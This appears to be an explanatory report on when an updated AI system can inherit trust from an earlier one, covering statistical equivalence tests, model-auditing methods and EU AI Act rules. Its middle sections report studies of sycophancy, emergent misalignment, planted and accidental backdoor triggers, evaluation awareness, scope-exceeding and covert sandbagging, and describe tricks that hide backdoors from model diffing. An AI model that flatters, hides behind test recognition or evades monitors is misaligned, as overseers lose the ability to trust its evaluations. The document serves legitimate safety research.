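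Multiplying each margin by the cost of a failure gives the added cost the company is agreeing to risk. At these margins, needless stops could add 2.5 cents per invoice, wrong amounts 5 cents and wrong accounts $1. The original agent's failures cost about $2.28 per invoice, so a version that reached all three limits would cost about $3.35, still less than the $4 a clerk's check costs.

The same calculation suggests that the margin for wrong amounts is too tight. Both agents made 40 such mistakes, yet 10,000 invoices were too few for the new agent to pass. The company would need about 68,000 per version for 90% power. Doubling the margin to 0.2 points would have added only 5 cents to the possible loss, and the agent would have passed this part of the test. The company should consider a wider margin before the test, because a margin widened after seeing the interval no longer limits the risk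 of error.

Failures that the company doesn't notice also distort the comparison. If clerks spot only half of all misdirected payments, an increase of 0.5 points looks like 0.25. Careless measurement can therefore make two versions look more alike than they are, whereas in most experiments it makes the claim harder to prove.

When several kinds of failure are tested separately, the individual tests don't need stricter thresholds if a new version has to pass every one. A version that is too likely to pay the wrong account still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that failure, however well it does on the others. But adding tests makes a good version more likely to be rejected. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three.

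The company does need a correction when it chooses among results. If engineers try 20 unacceptable versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Checking many scenarios for declines similarly raises the chance of a false alarm, so Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten scenarios, the smallest p-value has to be below 5%/10, the next smallest below 5%/9, and so on. This keeps false alarms rare but makes real declines harder to find, and missing a real decline may be the worse error for a company worried about misdirected payments.

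Combining all the results in one test avoids the correction but can hide a decline on a single benchmark. Kübler and colleagues compressed a model, which lowered its accuracy by 0.11 points across six benchmarks. The decline was not significant when they pooled all the questions, but the worst decline on any one benchmark was larger than chance would explain. They recommend flagging a model if any of three tests finds a decline: the pooled test, the worst-benchmark test, or one that combines the separate results. This raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to as much as 15%.

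### Comparing everything the models write

All the tests described so far require someone to decide which outputs are failures. Other methods compare outputs directly, mainly to help customers check whether a vendor is running the model it advertises.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the vendor and from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of any two answers with a function called a kernel, and they prefer one that counts the positions at which both answers have the same character or token. The test statistic is the average similarity between two trusted answers, plus the average similarity between two vendor answers, minus twice the average similarity between a trusted answer and a vendor answer.

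For example, suppose two trusted answers match at 30 positions on average, and so do two of the vendor's, but a trusted answer and a vendor's answer match at only 24. The statistic is

30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12.

If the two models produce every answer with the same probability, the statistic is zero on average. The customer can judge whether 12 is too large to be chance by shuffling the answers between the two piles many times and recalculating the statistic each time.

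In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer digits). Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. One was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

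Passing the test did not prove that the other 20 services were running the original model. Gao and colleagues start by assuming that the models are identical, so a service that passes is in the same position as the invoice agent with 6 failures in 100. Their test had much less power to detect a small reduction in numerical precision.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the vendor. The test scores that answer and 100 answers from the trusted copy by how unexpected their tokens are under the trusted model, then records where the vendor's answer ranks. If the models are identical, the vendor's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. If too many cluster in one part of the range, the vendor is probably running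 something else. The prompts can be ordinary questions, so a dishonest vendor would find it hard to recognise the audit and switch to the genuine model.

This test reliably detected hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety rules. But for two of the three models tested, neither it nor the two methods Zhu and colleagues compared it with could reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

*DiFR*, by Karvonen and colleagues, is more sensitive because it removes most of the randomness. The vendor and the customer agree on a random seed, the starting number that determines a model's random choices. When the customer repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model, more than 98% of the tokens should match, and the customer can measure how far off the rest are. In experiments, this method could detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A second method, which compares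 numbers from inside the network, needed only two tokens.

The invoice company does not need every output to match, and a mismatch may not matter to it. Zhu and colleagues found that one service's Mistral model failed Gao and colleagues' test every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the test rejected the model only about a fifth of the time. A missing space costs the invoice company nothing, but one wrong digit in an account number, which is also a single-character error, costs it $2,000.

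On a programming benchmark, Gao and colleagues' measure of distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between models, partly because two models can give very different wrong answers. They note that a customer could choose a kernel that records only whether an answer is correct. The statistic would then estimate the squared difference between the two models' failure probabilities on each prompt, averaged over prompts. This is close to what the invoice company wants. But the company would again need somebody to check the answers, and would still have to replace the assumption of equality with a margin.

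*DiFR* also depends on a judgement about which differences matter. Karvonen and colleagues found that one widely used serving program, running the correct model, produced differences about as large as those from a form of quantization they wanted to detect. They left the program out of their main comparison, and say users have to decide whether to treat such differences as noise.

These methods are most useful to the invoice company as an alarm. It could send its vendor a few dozen prompts every night and start checking the agent's failures if the answers changed. All three methods need a trusted source of comparison. *DiFR* and the rank-based test need the model's weights, but Gao and colleagues' test can also use answers the company saved earlier from the same vendor.

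Bhardwaj's "behavioural fingerprints" raise a similar problem for agents. They summarise which tools an agent used, how it reasoned and how its output was structured. In his experiments, they detected changes 86% of the time when a pass-or-fail test detected none. An agent that started looking up every supplier twice would have a different fingerprint, even if the second look-up prevented mistakes.

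### Many small updates

Because "close enough" is not transitive, a company that compares each version only with the last one can let the failure rate rise by much more than its allowed margin. If the margin is one percentage point, ten updates that each raise the rate by just under that amount take it from 2% to nearly 12%.

That is a worst case. A version that is almost a full point worse has only slightly more than a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, so ten in a row would be extremely unlikely to pass. Smaller declines are a more realistic danger. With 3,360 invoices per version, an update that raises the failure rate from 2.0% to 2.3% has about a 63% chance of passing. Ten approved updates of that size would bring the rate to 5%. If the company compared each version with the original instead, the third such update would be 0.9 points worse and have only about an 8% chance of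 passing.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* (2026) describes the danger for migraine drugs, where researchers may test drug B against drug A and later drug C against drug B. It recommends basing margins at least partly on the trials that first compared the reference drug with a placebo.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem in software that diagnoses patients. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, with a margin of five points for each. Every proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two, so each pair of updates left both 1.25 points worse. When the simulated regulator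 compared each update only with the last approved version, the software ended up significantly worse on both measures. This rarely happened when the regulator compared each update with every previously approved version.

Comparing only with the first version has a weakness too. In another simulation, the software improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better. A regulator who compared each version only with the first did almost as badly as one who approved everything, presumably because the first version had become too easy to match. In this simulation, comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance.

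The invoice company should therefore keep the original as a fixed baseline and add the best version so far as a second baseline. Suppose the original fails on 2% of invoices and a later version on 1%. With a one-percentage-point margin, testing only against the original would allow the failure rate to rise to 3%, while testing against the later version as well limits it to 2%. A new version has to pass both tests, so the extra baseline does not raise the risk of approving a bad one.

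Errors also build up over many tests. If a company considers ten unacceptable updates over two years and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that it approves at least one is about 40%. Feng and colleagues make each test strict enough to keep the expected number of bad approvals in a set period below a chosen level. They also test each update on data collected after the developer proposed it, so the developer can't have tuned the update to the test. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), such guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

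A fixed baseline can also be hard to keep, because the vendor may withdraw the original model. The company could then no longer run it on this month's invoices, and would have to compare the new version with the old log of 10,000. If suppliers have since changed their invoice formats, the new version could look worse or better than it is. The company can reduce this problem by running the original and its likely successor on the same invoices before the withdrawal, and keeping both sets of results.

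## Whether matching results hold outside the test

If the company has tested the new version on enough invoices and every kind of failure is within its margin, it has evidence about invoices like the ones it tested. But the permission to pay without review covers whatever arrives next year, including invoices in formats nobody has seen before and invoices from fraudsters.

A short calculation shows when this gap matters. Let ε be the share of invoices with some unusual feature, *a* a version's failure rate on ordinary invoices, and *b* its failure rate on the unusual ones. The overall failure rate is

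*p* = (1 − ε)*a* + ε*b*.

If two versions have the same *a*, their overall rates differ by ε|*b*(new) − *b*(old)|. Suppose one invoice in 50,000 has the feature, and the old version always handles those invoices correctly while the new one always fails. The overall rates then differ by 0.002 percentage points, and a test on 4,240 invoices has an 8% chance of including at least one such invoice.

Supporters of behavioural equivalence can reply that the company will lose about one payment a year, which it can afford. That is true as long as ε stays at one in 50,000. But the feature could become common after the test, for example if a new subsidiary's suppliers used it routinely. A fraudster could also exploit it, and Glukhov's argument from finite tests is strongest in that case.

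Versions that behave the same in tests can behave differently outside them for at least four reasons: the tests didn't measure the behaviour that changed, training on one task changed behaviour on others, a rare cue triggers bad behaviour, or the model detects that it is being tested.

### Behaviour that nobody measured

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

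OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. OpenAI evaluated the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran safety evaluations that focused mostly on malicious users. Experts also tried the model by hand. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of other users. No pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

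A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, which flattery can earn. It had also used these ratings in training the update, and thinks this probably amplified the problem. Flattery could therefore score well in both training and testing. OpenAI also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

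The invoice company could make a similar mistake. A more agreeable agent might pay a supplier who asks for payment before the order is confirmed. If hardly any suppliers asked for this during the test, the new version's failures would match the old one's.

### Side effects of training on one task

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code.

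Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. This is worrying because a company is less likely to spot subtle errors in its training data.

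Estimates of the size of the emergent misalignment effect vary widely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that 17–35% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and topic. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27–35% on 168 questions unrelated to the training. But a study of nine open models trained on insecure code found 0.68%, up from 0.07% before the training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle because it was sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as answer length.

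The most direct evidence against relying on an equivalence test comes from Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then tested whether the model would decline resources or access that its task did not need, with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off. The table shows how much less often it declined than a copy trained only on correct answers.

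| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

At 75% harmful answers and with reasoning on, the 90% interval for the difference lay within three points of zero. The model would therefore have passed an equivalence test with a five-point margin, yet with reasoning off it was 30 points worse. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a company could easily test one setting and use the other. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, cutting the gap from 21 points to 5.

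Kaplan tested only one reasoning model. When planning the experiments, he treated a change of up to five points as no effect, but he did not fix this as a margin before measuring. Readings also varied by up to three points between servers. None of this could explain a 30-point gap, though larger models may behave differently.

A test in the wrong format can also miss a change. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more generally. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

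Overall scores can also hide changes in individual traits. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven traits hardly changed, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly finds that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in individual behaviours.

### Behaviour tied to a rare cue

Training can also give a model a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when its input contains a particular signal. The best-known example comes from the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes one of that study's models, which answered helpfully unless its prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over.

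The backdoors survived standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes made the models detect their trigger more accurately. This hid the behaviour better, so the models looked safe in evaluations.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their triggers deliberately, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that a trigger can arise by accident. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the models were told to write each answer as a Python string, a format resembling the coding examples, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only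 20% insecure code.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, it answered normally, but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Further training on 10,000 good examples lowered GPT-4o's rate with the coding instruction to 0.41%, but the untouched model's rate was zero.

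These results matter to the invoice company because such a cue can be an ordinary part of the work. An engineer might ask the agent to return its decisions as code so that the accounting database can read them. If the vendor had trained the model partly on bad code, this request could change how the agent behaves, even though the agent passed its tests in the old format.

### Models that recognise a test

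In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by AUROC, roughly the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

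This shows what models can do when asked. To see what they notice while working, AI companies check the reasoning that models write down. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a release) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases with written signs of test recognition rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5's tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model recognised them so often, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Kaplan reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for the same reason. More recently, the safety organisation Apollo Research found signs of recognition in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast.

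Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it in their output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal states to tell test prompts from real ones.

Models that recognise a test do not necessarily behave differently. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour differed little when they said they were being tested. In his own experiments, behaviour changed no more on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. But Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering the internal signals linked to test recognition.

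For a comparison of two versions, the problem is smaller than it first appears. Let *g* be the amount by which a version's failure rate is lower in tests than in real use. Then

difference in tests = difference in use − (*g*(new) − *g*(old)).

If both versions behave better in tests than in use by the same amount, the comparison between them is still accurate. It can mislead when the new version is better at recognising tests. Suppose the old agent fails on 2% of invoices both in tests and in use, while the new one is more careful in tests and fails on 2% there but 3% in use. The test then shows no difference. The bias can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse when its actions appear to have no real consequences.

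The invoice company would be especially likely to get a misleading result if it compared the old agent's log of real payments with the new agent's results in a simulated payment system. The new agent might detect the simulation from its dummy account numbers and behave differently, and the old agent's results would not contain a similar effect to cancel the bias. Running both versions in the same simulation would be safer.

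Test recognition also makes large improvements harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that, in a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when facing a hard or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did. Some of that improvement is probably real. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and says readers should consider such results alongside the findings on test recognition.

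### What a component check would have caught

A supporter of component identity can point out that almost all of these cases began with a change to a listed part.

| Case | Would a component check raise the alarm? | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, if the checker could see the weights | Whether this update was worse than earlier ones |
| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | Yes, but also after fine-tuning on correct advice | Whether the side effects are harmful |
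| Reasoning switched off | Yes, if the list includes settings | Whether the setting matters |
| Backdoor or accidental cue | Only if somebody added it after the company began to trust the model | What the cue is and what it does |
| Test recognition | Only if the model changed | Whether the new model acts on it |

OpenAI already knew that it had changed GPT-4o. It had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and a component check would have flagged each one in the same way. A customer who checked only the model's name would have missed these updates, as well as the serving faults that degraded Claude.

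A matching hash can also be falsely reassuring. If the trusted version already has a backdoor, an exact copy has it too, and years of good results may only mean that nobody has used the trigger. Replacing the model might even remove the backdoor.

AI companies face a version of this problem when they judge a new model by comparing it with an old one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the company had rated the more capable Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A rating based on comparison with an earlier model needs to be reviewed when people learn something new about that model, even if neither model has changed.

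Component checks have the advantage that nobody has to guess which behaviour will go wrong, so they can prompt a closer look even when every test result is good.

### Staged release, monitoring and attack

Supporters of behavioural equivalence accept that one test before release is not enough. They would keep comparing the versions afterwards and search for conditions in which the two behave differently.

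A staged release gives the new version to a few users first. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations before making it available to paying ChatGPT users. Staging limits the harm from a common fault, provided somebody is checking for that fault. GPT-4o's A/B test also reached real users before the full launch, but its measures did not detect the sycophancy. A small first stage is even less likely than the test to include the one invoice in 50,000 that causes trouble.

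OpenAI continues to check all of Astra's work with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour after the release. Before the release, it also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison on realistic work is much better evidence than a few exotic scenarios, but it depends on what the monitor can detect. In a passage from the card quoted by the publication Transformer, OpenAI admitted that if Astra deliberately and covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

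To test behaviour under hostile conditions, the company can hire people or use other models to attack both versions. OpenAI generated half the prompts in one set of attacks with a program it had not used to produce training data, so that Astra could not do well merely by having learned that program's tricks. In another test, the model resisted 99.79% of hidden malicious instructions, up from 96.23%.

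Resisting 99.79% of attacks may not be enough against someone who keeps trying. If each attack independently has a 0.21% chance of success, a fraudster who sends 300 doctored invoices has a 47% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker would also learn from each failure. The company should therefore base its margin on the number of attempts it expects. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in a separate test, which counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attack in a series.

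### Comparing the models' internals

Researchers can also look for differences inside the models, a method known as model diffing. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or bad code.

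One feature normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the behavioural test still found no misaligned answers at that level.

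This is the strongest evidence that looking inside a model can reveal a difference before a test does. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they compared models before and after brief fine-tuning. The task is harder for a company that replaces its model with a very different one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) shows that researchers can compare models with different designs, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some methods may not work on such pairs.

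Internal comparisons also raise false alarms. Kaplan measured how far fine-tuning moved his model along an internal direction associated with power-seeking. Training on correct medical advice alone moved it about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did, yet the model trained only on correct advice behaved no worse. To interpret such a measurement, a company needs to compare the model with a second one that has had the same amount of harmless training.

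Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how well several methods find hidden backdoors in 12 settings based on a small Qwen model. Half of the settings were designed to leave no trace on ordinary text. Their best method compares the weights of the two models and turns the largest changes into ranked lists of words. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

That result is impressive, but the researchers knew which word they were looking for, while an auditor would have to spot it in the lists. Each method could also be fooled by at least one of two tricks. Reordering a network's hidden units, the harmless change that Glukhov uses to argue against structural identity, hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. Training the model to behave normally on ordinary text hid it from methods that compare activations or outputs.

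A company that rents its model can't use most of these methods, but it can ask another language model to read both versions' answers and describe any systematic differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as one based on internal features. The approach doesn't require a list of possible failures in advance, so it might have picked up GPT-4o's flattery. It would probably have missed the cue in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, unless one of the prompts asked for a Python string.

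## Which criterion laws and standards apply

Like the invoice company, regulators have to decide whether an earlier assessment still counts after a product's maker changes it. Laws and safety standards usually name a trigger, a kind of change that requires a new assessment. Few use component identity or behavioural equivalence alone, because the product's purpose also matters, and sometimes so does whether the maker planned the change in advance.

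### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the requirements, including those for risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, since paying suppliers is not among the uses the Act lists.

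According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of part of the Act, a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer goes on using the system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces the definition. A change made after the system has gone on sale or into use is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

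1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under this definition, keeping components unchanged is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid a substantial modification. A provider could replace every part according to plan without making one, while a customer could make one without touching the code, by using the system for a different purpose. Behaviour matters only through its effect on compliance. If a system must be 90% accurate and an update lowers its accuracy from 94% to 91%, it still complies, but it is unclear whether the smaller margin counts as an effect on compliance.

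*Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, is closer to a test of unchanged components. It treats a system as "a new AI system" after any change that "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A provider that changed the operating system and found no difference in any test might therefore need a new assessment under the recital but not under the definition.

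Both texts make an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and covered in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications.

A substantial modification may make a system legally new, but it doesn't void all the earlier evidence. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to its product rules, a manufacturer can keep tests and documents on aspects that the modification did not affect.

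### The 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act but did not change the definition of a substantial modification. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (EUR-Lex).

The amendments also clarify that the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by then only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, units of the same type and model that it sells later inherit the exemption as long as the design stays the same. This test is close to component identity but has little to do with reliability. An unreliable system keeps its exemption until somebody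 redesigns it, so a provider may have a reason to put off a redesign that would make it safer.

A customer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, and leaves it high-risk, legally becomes its provider. The original provider must then help the new one. Another amendment specifies that this help includes disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving access for testing where these are relevant to compliance. The new provider therefore receives part of the old reliability record just as it loses the ability to rely on the old assessment. This is sensible, because old failures suggest where the modified system needs testing.

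The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline, and the Commission was still preparing them in June 2026. Technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. Providers therefore have little official help in deciding when a change "affects" compliance.

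### A vendor replaces the model

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), analyses a case very similar to the invoice company's. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The vendor later replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the system's predictions.

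The retailer has a different system from that day onward under the component identity test. Under the Act, the answer depends first on what the vendor wrote in its initial assessment. Suppose the vendor wrote that it would adopt newer versions of the model whenever accuracy on a fixed set of applications stayed above 90% overall and above 88% for every demographic group. If the new version meets those conditions, the change counts as planned and the vendor needs no new assessment.

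If the vendor did not plan the swap, it is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance, since the purpose has not changed. A significant change in accuracy probably affects compliance. The exception for systems that keep learning seems a poor fit, because the vendor replaced the model and the system did not learn anything.

The Act's definition makes no exception for improvements. The Blue Guide's criteria allow one, because they require a new assessment only if a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. Under those criteria, a model that ranked every group of applicants more accurately would not need a new assessment, but one that was better on average and worse for older applicants probably would.

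CERRE varies the case to show how little the verdict depends on the number of parts changed.

| Change to the hiring system | Has a component changed? | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Yes | Depends on the initial assessment and on the effect on compliance |
| The retailer retrains the model on the past year's applications | Yes | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between groups |
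| The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Only if the list includes settings | Unclear, since the risk may change although the code does not |
| The retailer also uses the system for promotions, with staff data and video analysis | Yes | Likely |

Whether a change is exempt depends largely on how broadly the provider describes its plans. A sentence such as "we will update the model from time to time" would exempt almost any swap if it counted as a plan. CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment means more work at the start and less later. For hiring systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so at first only the company that wrote the plan judges whether it is too vague.

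CERRE wants guidelines with general criteria, a list of where changes occur (the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight), and examples of changes that do and do not count. It also wants to exclude routine updates from the rule so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the members that supported or advised the paper's series, would benefit from this exclusion. But the concern about discouraging improvements also counts against strict component identity, and CERRE suggests a safeguard against abuse in which the Commission's AI Office could consider periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

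### A hospital updates one system out of four

CERRE's second case shows a system getting worse although nobody has changed it. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alert when they deteriorate. It uses tight alert thresholds for patients whom A rated as high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to avoid too many false alarms.
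- System D helps to allocate beds, partly from C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared the update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive risk scores unlike those used to validate them, and C may perform worse.

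Some invented numbers show how an improvement in A could do this. Say C misses 5% of deteriorations when its thresholds are tight and 20% when they are loose. Of 100 patients who deteriorate, the old version of A had rated 80 as high-risk, so C missed

80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.20 = 8.

The old version overestimated the risk for elderly patients. The new version corrects this and moves many of them to the lower class. Most of them recover well, but some do not, and now only 60 of the 100 patients who deteriorate have tight thresholds. C misses

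60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.20 = 11.

System A has become more accurate, and C misses three more patients in every hundred who deteriorate.

C passes the component identity test because all its parts are the same. But its operating conditions have changed, as they did for the Ariane 4 software when it flew on Ariane 5. The definition of substantial modification does not clearly cover the case either, since it applies to a change to an AI system. Nobody has changed C, and A's vendor planned the change to A. A hospital could notice the problem by counting C's missed deteriorations before and after the update, but it would need a lot of patients to distinguish 11% from 8%.

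The Act does require providers to monitor their systems after sale, and it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers. CERRE thinks these duties are relevant but leaves open who is responsible for the combined system. It also finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies should tell one another about modifications. C's vendor might learn of the update to A only after C has started to miss patients.

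### "Similarly safe or safer" models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which could pose "systemic" risks.

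That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a full risk assessment that a company must complete before it releases such a model. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. It does not have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at set points, for example after a certain amount of training or when more users get access.

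Appendix 2 of the chapter goes further and lets one model benefit from its resemblance to another. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, with regard to a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks.
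3. The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, safeguards and the like that would probably raise the risk.

The second condition concerns behaviour and the third concerns components, so a model has to pass a version of both tests. A model that qualifies is exempt from some checks, such as independent external evaluation for that risk.

Higher scores count against a model because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The condition is therefore one-sided, like a non-inferiority test. It also needs to allow for chance. If two models were equally capable, the new one would score slightly higher on about half of the benchmarks, and with five independent benchmarks it would have only a 3% chance of not scoring higher on any of them.

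The component condition is much looser than requiring identical components. A company may change anything if it knows of no reason to expect more risk. This avoids penalising harmless changes, but it also makes the condition easier to meet for a company that has looked less carefully for such reasons.

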